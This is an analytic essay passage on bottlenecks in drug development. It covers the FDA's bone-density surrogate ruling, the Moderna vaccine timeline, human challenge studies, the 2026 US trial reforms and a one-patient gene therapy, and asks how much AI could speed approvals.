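They sent the FDA their first formal letter in 2018, and the agency accepted a full plan in 2022. In March 2024 it promised a ruling within ten months, according to the ASBMR (2024), the American bone research society that supported the project. The ruling came 21 months later, on 19 December 2025, about 12 years after SABRE began. The FDA accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as a surrogate endpoint for Phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis.

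Teslo takes this as evidence that institutions, more than a shortage of intelligence, hold medicine back. The case supports her, since the data existed for most of those years. IFP goes further, suggesting that new markers, whose data researchers still have to generate, could take several decades. That is a lot to infer from one project, particularly one that was the first through a new FDA programme and had very little money. AI might also have helped with some of the work, such as merging dozens of old datasets, though probably less with the legal negotiations.

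Companies can also bypass the formal process. In July 2025, five months before the ruling, the FDA allowed Entera to use bone density as the main measure in its Phase 3 trial, with the measurement originally planned at 24 months. In June 2026, Entera Bio (2026) announced that the FDA had accepted a trial of about 750 women with the main measurement at 12 months, followed by another year of observation that can overlap with the agency's review.

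IFP estimates that a trial measuring bone density needs 500 to 1,000 patients and could cost less than $100 million. Companies could run at least five of these for the price of one fracture trial, each with about a tenth as many patients. The saving in time is smaller. Entera planned to start its trial in late 2026 and expects first results in the second half of 2028, so a trial with 12 months of treatment would still take about two years. In mid-October, Entera Bio's *Entera Presents Markedly Enhanced Anabolic Effects of EB613* (2026) still described the trial as planned.

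Investors have responded to the ruling. In July 2026 Entera, then worth $101 million on the stock market, raised $275 million, enough to pay for the trial and fund the company until 2030, according to Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026). Fierce Biotech's *Angitia raises $130M to challenge Amgen with bone-building bispecifics* reports another large round earlier in the year, but Angitia had also raised $120 million in 2024, before the ruling. Entera's round is better evidence of the ruling's effect because its chief executive had said that a small company like hers couldn't afford a trial that measured fractures.

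Delays also continue after approval. Fewer than 15% of patients who have broken a bone because of osteoporosis get any drug for it. Romosozumab reached few patients because of its cost, its heart warning and the need for injections. A tablet might reach more, though Entera has yet to show that its version prevents fractures as well as the injected drug.

### What a wrong surrogate can cost

The FDA was cautious partly because bone density had misled researchers before. Fluoride looked promising because it increased density, but a large trial found that it did not reduce fractures. Fluoride replaces part of the mineral in bone, which makes bone denser but more brittle. If regulators had approved the drug based on density alone, women would have taken something that weakened their bones, and doctors would have had little reason to suspect it because scans would have shown improvement.

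The researchers caught the mistake because they counted fractures, but the episode damaged confidence in bone density as a surrogate. From the mid-1990s, companies had to run large fracture trials to win approval. At a meeting in the early 2000s, experts still considered evidence on fractures "essential", according to Healio's *Endpoints beyond fracture promise to facilitate shorter trials* (2021). The mistake contributed to about thirty years of slower trials, including trials of drugs for which density was probably a good guide.

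Supporters of the new endpoint argue that fluoride would never reach a human trial today, because developers must first show in animals that gains in density make bones stronger. Most osteoporosis drugs also work differently from fluoride, by slowing the breakdown of bone or stimulating its growth. SABRE's researchers report in *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* that the relationship between density and fractures holds for drugs that act in different ways. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating new trials from the old data. In simulations with about 500 people, conclusions based on density generally agreed with those based on fractures.

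*Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) describes two questions the ruling leaves open. The evidence compares whole trials, so it doesn't show that an individual woman whose bone density rises is protected from fractures. A drug that works in a new way may also need more evidence, because past trials can't show how density relates to fractures for that kind of drug. If AI finds new biological targets, as its developers hope, the surrogate will be least reliable for the drugs AI contributed to most.

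Smaller trials also provide less evidence about safety. If 750 women were split evenly between a drug and a placebo, and serious heart problems were as common as in the second romosozumab trial, about nine women on the drug would have them and seven on the placebo, too small a difference to support a conclusion. If Merck had tested odanacatib in a trial of that size, the drug might well have reached the market before anyone noticed the strokes. Regulators can require companies to keep following patients after approval. Relying on this follow-up instead of larger trials would bring effective drugs to patients sooner, but some patients would take a harmful drug while researchers collected the evidence against it.

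## The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine: trials run in under a year

Moderna won emergency authorisation for its COVID-19 vaccine, mRNA-1273, less than a year after Chinese authorities published the genetic sequence of the virus. COVID-19 was spreading so fast in the United States in the autumn of 2020 that a vaccine trial could count enough cases within four months. Osteoporosis trials, by contrast, last for years because few of the women in them break a bone in any one year. Both sides of the bottleneck debate can cite the episode as evidence.

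The vaccine consists of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, inside tiny droplets of fat that get it into cells. The protein is the spike on the virus's surface, which the virus uses to enter human cells. The body's cells make copies of the spike, and the immune system learns to attack it.

### From sequence to authorisation

Chinese authorities shared the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. By 13 January, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of the vaccine, according to Moderna (2020). The company finished the first batch for use in people on 7 February, tested it, and shipped it to the NIH on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Phase 2 began in May, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*, and Phase 3 on 27 July. Moderna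 applied for emergency authorisation on 30 November, and the FDA granted it on 18 December. *Advances in COVID-19 mRNA vaccine development* also gives the date of the full licence, 31 January 2022.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence to finished design | 11 – 13 Jan | 2 | 0.6% |
| Design to first human dose | 13 Jan – 16 Mar | 63 | 18.4% |
| First human dose to start of Phase 3 | 16 Mar – 27 July | 133 | 38.9% |
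| Start of Phase 3 to request for authorisation | 27 July – 30 Nov | 126 | 36.8% |
| FDA review | 30 Nov – 18 Dec | 18 | 5.3% |
| Total | | 342 | 100% |

Testing in people took 259 of the 342 days, about three-quarters. Design took two days, so perfect AI design could have brought the authorisation forward by two days at most. Moderna had made its first batch by 7 February, so the vaccine existed for the last 315 days.

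### What the trial found

Researchers at 99 American sites gave half of the volunteers two injections of the vaccine, 28 days apart, and the other half a placebo. They then counted symptomatic, laboratory-confirmed cases of COVID-19, starting 14 days after the second injection. The length of the trial depended on how quickly cases occurred. According to the FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020), the final analysis was due after 151 cases, with earlier analyses after 53 and 106.

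Cases came in faster than planned. The first interim analysis, using data up to 7 November, included 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Two weeks later the total was 196. Part of the increase was a backlog of 18 cases that a committee had not yet checked at the first analysis.

*Efficacy and safety of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* (Baden, El Sahly and Essink, 2021) reported the final result for 30,420 volunteers. There were 185 COVID-19 cases in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 94.1% (95% confidence interval 89.3 to 96.8%). All 30 severe cases, including one death, were in the placebo group. The median follow-up was nine weeks after the second dose. Efficacy in people aged 65 and over was 86.4%, but this estimate is based on only 33 cases and has a wide confidence interval, from about 61% to 96%.

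Nine weeks of follow-up was too short to show how long protection would last. By late March 2021, after a median of about five months, efficacy was still 93%. With about 15,000 people vaccinated, the trial was also too small to reliably detect side effects that affect fewer than 1 person in 5,000. Researchers saw no severe allergic reactions soon after vaccination, but monitoring of the public later found about 2.5 cases per million doses.

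### Why testing took months and not years

Moderna started each trial phase before the previous one ended. According to the development plan that Moderna (2020) presented to advisers of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the company needed Phase 1 results after the second dose at the chosen strength, a safety report from Phase 2, and animal data showing that the vaccine protected against infection and didn't make the disease worse before it could start Phase 3. It did not need to complete Phase 1, in which researchers were to follow volunteers for a year after their second dose. The Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials were both still running when the FDA authorised the vaccine.

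Other companies did the same, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress. One company told the auditors that it normally spent six months reviewing Phase 2 data before moving to Phase 3, but this time took three weeks. (Insilico's gap between Phase 2a and the planned first Phase 3 patient was 25 months.) Some companies also ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on earlier animal studies of vaccines made with the same technology.

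Companies normally run phases in sequence to limit their losses, since each phase costs more than the one before and most products fail. At average success rates, a company that built a factory for every drug entering Phase 1 would build about 15 per approval, compared with about 1.7 if it waited until the start of Phase 3. Overlapping trials would also waste money. If 29% of drugs pass Phase 2, a company that started every Phase 3 trial before Phase 2 ended would start 3.4 for each drug that passed Phase 2. At a 45% pass rate, it would start 2.2.

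Better predictions of which drugs will work would therefore make it cheaper to overlap trial phases. Companies could then remove many of the gaps between them, which partly answers Teslo's objection that a higher success rate doesn't shorten trials.

In 2020, the US government took on most of the financial risk. Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020) lists an award of up to $483 million from a federal agency on 16 April, a month after the first human dose. On 1 May, the company signed a manufacturing deal with Lonza, a Swiss firm, with a goal of up to a billion doses a year. That goal assumed a dose of 50 micrograms, but Moderna later chose 100 micrograms for Phase 3, so the same amount of mRNA would make half as many doses. Moderna had to accept the risk of such errors because it was preparing to manufacture the vaccine before it had trial results.

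On 15 May the government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, so that one failure wouldn't end the programme. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

The vaccine trial recruited quickly, with first injections given between 27 July and 23 October, according to Medical Xpress (2020). That works out at about 3.5 people per site per day. Insilico plans to enrol one patient per centre every four months in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a rate about 400 times lower. Almost any adult could join the vaccine trial, whereas Insilico needs people with a rare lung disease. The vaccine researchers also recruited people who were likely to catch the virus. About 82% of participants had jobs that exposed them to it, and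 a quarter worked in health care.

The FDA also began its review before all the data had arrived. Moderna's November request was based on the first interim analysis. The company sent the final datasets on 7 December, and the agency had validated them by the next day. FDA staff acknowledged that they checked the later data less thoroughly. An emergency authorisation also requires less evidence than a licence, although the FDA had told companies in advance that it wanted efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%.

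Making enough vaccine took longer than testing it. Operation Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first due by January 2021. By the end of that month, companies had released 63.7 million. Manufacturers had too few plants that could fill sterile vials, and one facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week.

### The same trial at a tenth of the infection rate

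The placebo group had 56.5 COVID-19 cases per 1,000 people per year of follow-up, compared with 3.3 in the vaccine group. With about 14,000 people in each group, those rates equal roughly 840 cases a year in total.

At a tenth of the infection rate, the same trial would collect about 84 cases a year. It would need about 22 months of follow-up to reach the 151 cases the plan required, and with recruitment it would take roughly two years instead of four months. Researchers might stop sooner, because the first interim analysis, at 53 cases, would come after about eight months and a vaccine this effective would probably pass it. But most drugs are much less effective, so their developers usually have to wait for the full number of events.

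A tenth of the COVID-19 rate is about 0.57% a year, close to the 0.5% rate of hip fractures in the osteoporosis example. The formula for the number of events is the same for both diseases, so if hip fractures occurred as often as COVID-19 infections, a company could test a bone drug in months.

Enlarging the trial would not have helped much either. Researchers could have offset the lower rate with ten times as many volunteers, but recruiting 300,000 people at the 2020 pace would have taken more than two years.

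A higher infection rate, however, would hardly have shortened the trial. The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the second dose, because most harmful effects of vaccines start within six weeks. Even if all 30,000 people had joined on the first day, the wait between doses and the two months afterwards would have taken about 88 days, or 70% of the time Phase 3 took before Moderna's request. Neither money nor a better vaccine could have removed this minimum wait, though regulators could have chosen a shorter follow-up period.

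### What other diseases could copy

Some of the methods would work for almost any drug. Companies can overlap phases, plan early looks at the data, build factories in advance and agree on the evidence with regulators before the trial starts. All of this costs money, and someone has to bear the losses when a product fails. Warp Speed spent $13 billion, or about $2.2 billion for each of its six vaccines. If the government spent that much on each of 50 drugs a year, it would pay more than $100 billion annually.

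Developers could also reuse the technology for other infections. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* reports that production of an mRNA vaccine can begin as soon as researchers know the target's sequence, and that early mRNA influenza vaccines protected mice, ferrets and pigs. Later versions of Moderna's vaccine needed less initial testing. Researchers gave groups of 20 people boosters adapted to a new variant and measured how well their blood neutralised the virus. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* describes how researchers compared blood samples from the Phase 3 volunteers with their later infections to find out whether antibody levels can serve as a surrogate endpoint.

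The two-day design depended on years of earlier research. From work on MERS, a related coronavirus, scientists already knew that the spike protein was a good target and how to hold it in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell. Moderna had also started human trials of nine other vaccines for infectious diseases, with more than 1,400 participants. If the timeline included that research, design would account for a much larger share of the total. For a disease without a known target, AI could still save years before the first trial.

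The mRNA technology also didn't make Moderna's other vaccines arrive quickly. In March 2020, no company had an approved mRNA product, and Moderna's vaccine against cytomegalovirus, a virus that can harm babies in the womb, was still in Phase 2. Its COVID-19 vaccine reached the public first because it had far more funding and because the disease was infecting large numbers of people.

Two other conditions, an endpoint that arrives in weeks and political priority, are rare. Symptoms of COVID-19 appear within days of infection, while a drug for early Alzheimer's disease may take years to show a benefit. Officials used emergency powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other orders, sent military staff to help with quality control and sped up visas for foreign technicians. Manufacturers also moved capacity from other products, which a country can't do for every medicine at once. The government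 had dissolved the partnership by January 2022, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

### Tenfold faster trials, or proof that design was never slow

The optimistic reading starts from how quickly the vaccine was developed. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), but Moderna's took 342 days, about a tenth as long. Amodei's figure of nine months matches the time from the first human dose to emergency authorisation.

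The tenfold figure overstates the speedup, because the ten years usually include discovery and end with a full licence. The FDA licensed Moderna's vaccine just over two years after the sequence appeared. By that measure, development was about five times faster than usual. That is still a large gain, and it came from changes to trials, funding and regulation.

The vaccine can also be read as evidence that faster design achieves little on its own. Gigafact, a fact-checking project, confirms that Moderna finalised its design in two days, and notes that the need for careful trials limits how fast anyone can deploy such vaccines. Even with government funding, plenty of volunteers and widespread infection, testing took more than 100 times as long as design.

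The evidence supports both readings. Much of the usual time in trials can be removed, and AI removed very little of it in 2020. For Amodei's forecast, the important question is whether a developer could get similar speed without an emergency. Overlapping steps and faster reviews are probably achievable for drugs that look very likely to work. But the speed of the Phase 3 trial depended on the epidemic, and a drug for a slow or rare disease would not have that advantage.

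### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them all to the germ under medical supervision, so they don't have to wait for infections to occur naturally. Scientists have done this with influenza since the 1930s.

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, a 2020 proposal, suggested recruiting healthy people aged 20 to 45 who lived where the virus was already spreading. They would have had a substantial risk of infection anyway, and their risk of dying from it would have been low. Researchers would first have to find a dose of virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than a natural infection would.

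Such trials can be very small. If half of the placebo group and 3% of the vaccinated group became infected, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a sample size of about ten people per group. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, so a real trial would enrol more. Moderna's trial needed 30,000 people because only a small fraction of them caught the virus during the trial.

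Britain ran the first COVID-19 challenge study, which took about as long to prepare as Moderna's vaccine took to develop. The government commissioned the study in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, but the first volunteers began only in March 2021, 11 weeks after the FDA authorised the vaccine.

The challenge study's first aim was to establish a safe way of infecting people, and it did not test a vaccine. The researchers recruited 36 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 and dropped two who had developed antibodies before the study began. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that they put a small dose of virus into the noses of the other 34, and that 18 became infected. Most of the 18 had mild symptoms, and none became seriously ill. Volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least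 14 days, until two daily swabs in a row were clear, and researchers followed them for about a year. *Human challenge models for vaccine development* calls it the only challenge study set up and run during a pandemic.

The main ethical objection is that doctors would deliberately give healthy people a disease with unknown long-term effects and no reliable cure. Supporters answer that adults may accept risks for the benefit of others, as live kidney donors do, and that a faster vaccine could save many lives. But informed consent was harder in 2020 than it is for influenza, because researchers could not tell volunteers how likely lasting harm was. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* describes follow-up visits for up to a year after infection, but findings from those visits would have come too late to inform the volunteers' decision to take part.

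There are also scientific objections to challenge studies. Results from healthy people in their twenties may not apply to those who most need a vaccine. In Moderna's trial, efficacy appeared lower in older people, which a challenge study limited to young adults would have missed. A study of a few dozen people also provides almost no evidence about rare side effects. The FDA wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people with at least a month of follow-up after the last dose, so Moderna would still have needed a large trial, and a challenge study would probably have saved only a few weeks.

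Challenge trials would save much more time for an infection that spreads slowly, for which an ordinary trial might take years. Researchers need a treatment for the infection or good evidence that it will stay mild, and they need to develop the method before a vaccine is ready to test. The British team now hopes to use its method for vaccines that reduce transmission, such as nasal sprays. But most adults already have antibodies against the virus, so Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, had to run a separate study of infection in such people. Challenge trials can't be used for cancer, osteoporosis or lung fibrosis, because doctors can't ethically give people those diseases to test a drug.

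## Faster rules for human testing: US reforms and a one-patient gene therapy

Moderna's vaccine reached the public in under a year partly because the FDA let companies overlap trial phases and reviewed the data as they arrived. In 2026 the US government began changing the rules for ordinary drugs too. Its stated motive was competition with China, but the reforms also help show how much of the delay in drug development comes from rules.

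Rules slow a drug down by adding paperwork and waiting around each trial, and by determining how much evidence a company must collect before it can sell the drug. Most of the 2026 measures reduce the paperwork. Collecting the evidence takes far more time, and requiring less of it is riskier.

### Before the first human dose

When an American company files an IND, the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial from starting by imposing a "clinical hold". Those 30 days are a small part of the wait. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing*, companies take more than a year on average to get from a preparatory meeting with the FDA to their final application. With ethics review and contracts, Phase 1 often starts two years after that meeting.

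In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Karim Mikhail, who directs the FDA centre that regulates vaccines and gene therapies, points to delays both before and after a company applies to start a trial. Companies get one advisory meeting to settle questions of toxicology, manufacturing and trial design. They are often unsure what a Phase 1 trial requires, and send too much data for fear that the FDA will put the trial on hold. After the FDA clears the trial, they still have to get approval from an institutional review board (the ethics committee that protects volunteers), sign contracts with hospitals and recruit patients.

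Mikhail also says that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States, compared with nine months in China. Nguyen's two years cover a different period, which ends when Phase 1 starts. The two figures may still be versions of one estimate, so adding them would be a mistake.

The National Center for Health Research, a non-profit organisation, opposes the FDA's main remedy because the agency has not shown that its 30-day review is a major barrier. Of 1,410 first applications in the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA put 125 (8.9%) on hold, according to the organisation's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026). More than half of the held applications became active within a year. If each hold lasted a full year, preventing all of them would save an average of about one month per drug. The figures are old, and the organisation wants the FDA to publish newer ones. But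 Mikhail also places most of the delay outside the 30 days, so any large saving has to come from preparation and start-up.

### The 2026 reforms

On 22 June 2026 the US health department (HHS) announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of measures across several of its agencies. The FDA rewrote its web page on the manufacturing data required for a first human trial, and estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is necessary. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, reports that companies often submit more shelf-life data than a short trial needs. The FDA also opened a phone line for questions about Phase 1 trials.

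TrialBlazer also covers later trials. The FDA issued draft guidance under which one good late-stage trial, backed by other evidence, will often be enough for approval. HHS says other agencies are working to speed up trial start-up at cancer centres and to use electronic health records to tell patients about trials. Its inspector general has asked whether to relax the anti-kickback rules that affect payments to participants. The measures that help with recruitment could matter more than the changes to paperwork, because enrolment takes over a year on average.

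The Expedited IND pilot, which the FDA (2026) launched on 15 September, changes how companies prepare and submit an application. The agency expects to choose eight to ten pairs, each with a drug company and a "qualified research institution", such as a university hospital or contract research firm. The institution advises the company on its data and trial plan. The company then sends the FDA each part of the application as it is finished, usually toxicology, then manufacturing, then the trial plan, and the FDA responds to each.

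The 30-day clock starts only when the last part arrives, although the FDA could clear the trial sooner, according to the FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026). Meanwhile, the institution can start the ethics review and negotiate with hospitals, which now usually happens after clearance. Applications closed on 30 October. In November, the agency's acting commissioner described strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*. Nguyen reports that the FDA aims to finalize the list of participants by 18 December.

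A separate programme speeds up the reporting of trial results to the FDA. Hospitals normally send trial data to the company, which analyses them and submits them to the FDA much later. In two cancer trials that the FDA announced in April 2026, software sends the main safety and benefit signals to the company and the agency at the same time. AstraZeneca is running one, a Phase 2 trial in patients with untreated mantle cell lymphoma, and Amgen is running the other. The FDA has received and checked signals from the AstraZeneca trial, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Piloting Real-Time Review of Clinical Trial Data From AstraZeneca, Amgen* (2026).

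The FDA also proposed a wider pilot of AI in early-phase trials, which drew nearly 200 comments (Cooley, *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, 2026). Companies and academics asked the agency to state its goals more clearly (Al-Faruque, *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, 2026). The FDA planned to choose participants in August (RAPS, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*), but a late-October summary from the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader does not name any (*ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs*, 2026).

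SURPASS is the most ambitious of the four. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, launched it on 30 September. The agency wants researchers to build permanent trials that drugs can join and leave, without the usual division into phases. Simulations, including digital twins, would help design each test, and AI agents would do much of the administrative work.

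Drugs in such a trial can share a control group. Four separate trials, each with 100 patients on a drug and 100 on a placebo, need 800 patients, while a single trial with one shared placebo group needs 500. Sharing a control group doesn't shorten the patients' treatment, however.

SURPASS also aims to let researchers analyse the data at any time. With ordinary statistics, each extra check raises the risk of mistaking chance for a benefit. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold carry about a 14% risk of a false positive. Methods that remain valid at every check require stronger evidence each time. Trials of very effective drugs would finish early, but trials of drugs with modest effects might need more patients than they would with one final analysis.

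ARPA-H asked teams for summaries of their proposals by 30 November, so SURPASS has no trials to judge yet. The agency also announced three related projects. One of them, STACK, would use AI to open trial sites faster and to turn hospitals with no research experience into sites, according to BioSpace. If it works, STACK would ease the shortage of sites that could leave AI-designed drugs waiting for trials.

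| Measure | Stage it affects | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules on manufacturing data | Preparation for Phase 1 | Published June 2026 |
| One late-stage trial plus other evidence | Phase 3 and approval | Draft, comments closed 22 September |
| Expedited IND pilot | Application and start of Phase 1 | Applications closed 30 October, participants due by 18 December |
| Real-time trials | Reporting in early trials | Two trials announced, wider pilot planned |
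| SURPASS | Design, analysis and running of trials | Proposal summaries due 30 November |

### Australia and China

Many companies already avoid the American start-up process by running their first human trials elsewhere. In Australia, a company can use a notification scheme, in which an ethics committee reviews the trial and the regulator doesn't review study data beforehand. Dosing can begin within five to six weeks, and a company can claim a 43.5% tax rebate on its research spending, according to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026). China still requires a regulator's review, but the review now takes 30 working days for eligible innovative drugs, down from 60.

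| | United States | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review before the trial | 30 calendar days | None | 30 working days for eligible drugs |
| Time to start | Often two years from the first FDA meeting | 5–6 weeks to first dose | Within 12 weeks of the application |

The start-up times are measured from different points, which exaggerates the American disadvantage. Australian ethics committees also ask for toxicology results, which take time to produce. The reviews themselves are comparable in length. China's fast track takes thirty working days, or about six weeks, which is longer than the ordinary American review. China's advantage must come from other steps, and recruitment probably contributes the most. Mondaq reports that Chinese sites can enrol patients two to three times faster because more of their patients have not yet had treatment.

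The FDA says that China overtook the United States in its share of the world's Phase 1 trials in 2021. It estimates that the American share has fallen by about 10% since 2015. Across all phases, China accounted for 39% of clinical trials registered worldwide in 2024.

Developers of AI-designed drugs already use these routes. The first volunteers to take rentosertib were in Australia. According to Cyclarity Therapeutics (2026), the company used AI to design UDP-003, a drug meant to remove oxidised cholesterol from artery walls, and was already testing it in Australian patients when the FDA cleared an American trial in November 2026. Companies like these already have a quick way to begin Phase 1, so the American reforms may change where they run the trial more than when the drug is approved. Moving a trial from Australia to the United States would give American patients earlier access to it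 and the FDA closer oversight.

### What 6 to 12 months are worth

In the earlier example, a new drug takes 15.5 years from the start of discovery to approval. The FDA's estimated saving would shorten that by 3 to 6%. A more generous calculation also includes the 15 months that American companies would save if they completed Phase 1 as fast as Chinese ones.

| Time saved | New total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
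| 6 months | 15 years | 1.03 times |
| 12 months | 14.5 years | 1.07 times |
| 12 months, plus a 9-month Phase 1 instead of 24 | 13.25 years | 1.17 times |

The saving would matter slightly more if AI sped up the rest of the path. If discovery became instant, the path would take 10.5 years, and cutting another year would make it 1.11 times faster.

Even 12 months is probably too high for a well-run company, because the FDA's estimate applies to companies that would otherwise submit too much. Insilico took only 11 months to go from choosing rentosertib to giving the first human dose, including all the safety tests.

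The real-time programme might offer more. Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* reports a claim that "dead time" has grown from 25% to 45%. If dead time made up 45% of the whole path and the government could remove all of it, drug development would be 1.8 times as fast. Reporting data sooner would remove only some of it, because companies also pause to raise money, choose doses and decide whether to continue, as Insilico did before Phase 3.

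### A gene therapy for one patient

A much larger saving is possible when regulators accept a different kind of evidence. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with severe CPS1 deficiency. People with this disease lack a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea. Without it, ammonia builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy. Doctors can restrict protein and give drugs that remove nitrogen until the child is big enough for a liver transplant.

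HHS calls KJ's therapy the first fully personalised treatment based on CRISPR gene editing. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, Kiran Musunuru and colleagues in Philadelphia described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2025. One of KJ's two faulty copies of the gene had a single wrong letter that made his cells stop building the enzyme partway through. The team designed a base editor, a molecule that changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. They put the editor's mRNA, and a guide RNA that directs the editor to the right place, inside tiny droplets of fat like those in Moderna's vaccine. The droplets suit this disease because the liver readily takes them up from the blood.

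The team took about six months to develop the therapy. They compared editors and guides in cells that carried KJ's mutation, then tested the chosen combination in mice with the same mutation. They tested its safety in monkeys, looked for unwanted changes elsewhere in the DNA, and had a batch made for use in a patient. The FDA cleared the treatment for this one child a week after receiving the application. KJ got a low first dose in February 2025, when he was nearly seven months old, a higher one about three weeks later, and a third in April.

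In the seven weeks after the first infusion, KJ could eat more protein, and doctors halved his dose of the nitrogen-removing drug. He had no serious setback when he caught viral infections, which can be dangerous for children with this disease. The doctors saw no serious side effects. He went home in June after about ten months in hospital.

The team skipped the three trial phases, the control group and the long-term animal studies that a drug for wide use would normally need. With no earlier patients to guide the dose, they started low and increased it. A liver biopsy was too risky for KJ, so nobody knows what share of his liver cells the therapy corrected.

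The programme was so fast partly because genetic sequencing had shown exactly which DNA letter was wrong. A company that chooses a target for lung fibrosis, by contrast, may not learn until Phase 2 that it was mistaken. Changes in ammonia and protein tolerance also appeared within weeks, and the alternative was so dangerous that doctors and regulators could reasonably accept unknown risks. AI could have saved little time, because a base editor has to sit in a narrow position next to the wrong letter, which left few designs to test.

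A single case can't show how KJ would have done without the therapy. Doctors know the usual course of the disease, but it varies, and he was also receiving expert care. The evidence for a benefit is the timing of his improvement and his ability to tolerate more protein while taking less medicine. This is fairly convincing because the disease rarely improves by itself, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was.

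KJ's case provides almost no evidence about how often the treatment causes harm. If *n* patients take a treatment and none has a particular side effect, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true risk is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 95% for one patient, 26% for ten, and about 1% for 300. An unwanted edit might also cause cancer many years later, so doctors will have to follow KJ for a long time.

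### The plausible mechanism pathway

KJ's therapy was made for him alone, and permission to treat one child doesn't allow a company to sell a drug. In November 2025 the FDA's leaders proposed the plausible mechanism pathway, a way to approve such treatments for sale. The agency then issued draft guidance, and Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania sent the agency suggestions in April 2026, according to Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026).

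A developer has to identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease and show that the treatment acts on it or on something close to it. Researchers must also know how the disease progresses without treatment, because that history takes the place of a control group. The developer has to confirm that the treatment made the intended change and that patients improved. After several patients in a row do well, each perhaps with a slightly different version of the therapy, the FDA could approve it for sale. The company would have to keep collecting data after approval on lasting benefit, unwanted edits and children's development.

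Ordinarily, the trial provides the main evidence for a drug, and a company can win approval without fully understanding how the drug works. Witcher writes in *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?* that the new pathway shifts the main evidence from data to mechanism. KJ's disease, CPS1 deficiency, is so rare that an ordinary trial would be impractical. It affects roughly one in 1.3 million babies, or about three a year in the United States, and most of them have different mutations.

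Pooling patients with different mutations solves part of the problem. The fat droplets and the editor can stay the same from one patient to the next, so treating ten patients provides some evidence about the safety of those parts for an eleventh. But each new guide RNA may direct the editor to different wrong places in the DNA. Results from earlier patients can't reveal that risk, so developers would still have to test each guide in the laboratory.

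The pathway best fits severe diseases caused by known faults in a single gene, especially in tissues that a therapy can easily reach, such as the liver. Doctors can also remove blood-forming cells, edit them and return them. Many inherited diseases affect the brain or muscles, which are harder to reach. ARPA-H is funding its THRIVE programme to develop gene therapies that work inside the body and to run trials that cover several treatments and diseases at once. Those trials could show how much of the evidence for one therapy applies to the next.

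FDA leaders did not rule out using the pathway for more common diseases that lack a good treatment, but the reasoning behind it is much weaker there. Osteoporosis, lung fibrosis and most cancers have many interacting causes, so correcting one of them may not help. The heart drug pelacarsen also had a plausible mechanism, but it failed. If AI finds thousands of new targets for common diseases, the pathway would let few of the resulting drugs skip large trials.

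### Risks of faster approval

The Expedited IND pilot doesn't lower the official safety standard, because the FDA keeps the sole power to allow or stop a trial. Critics worry more about the research institutions that advise companies. After the pilot, companies would pay these institutions directly, and an institution might also run the trial and its ethics review. The National Center for Health Research argues that an adviser hoping for repeat business may play down a warning sign in animal tests. It wants the FDA to bar the same staff from both giving regulatory advice and judging the ethics, and to receive the institution's assessment unedited.

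One pharmaceutical group questioned whether outside institutions could match the expertise of FDA reviewers and warned that they might only add complexity, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot*. The rolling review also gives FDA staff more submissions to answer. The agency lost more than 3,000 employees in 2025 and wants to hire about 2,200, BioSpace reports, so staffing could determine how well the idea works on a larger scale.

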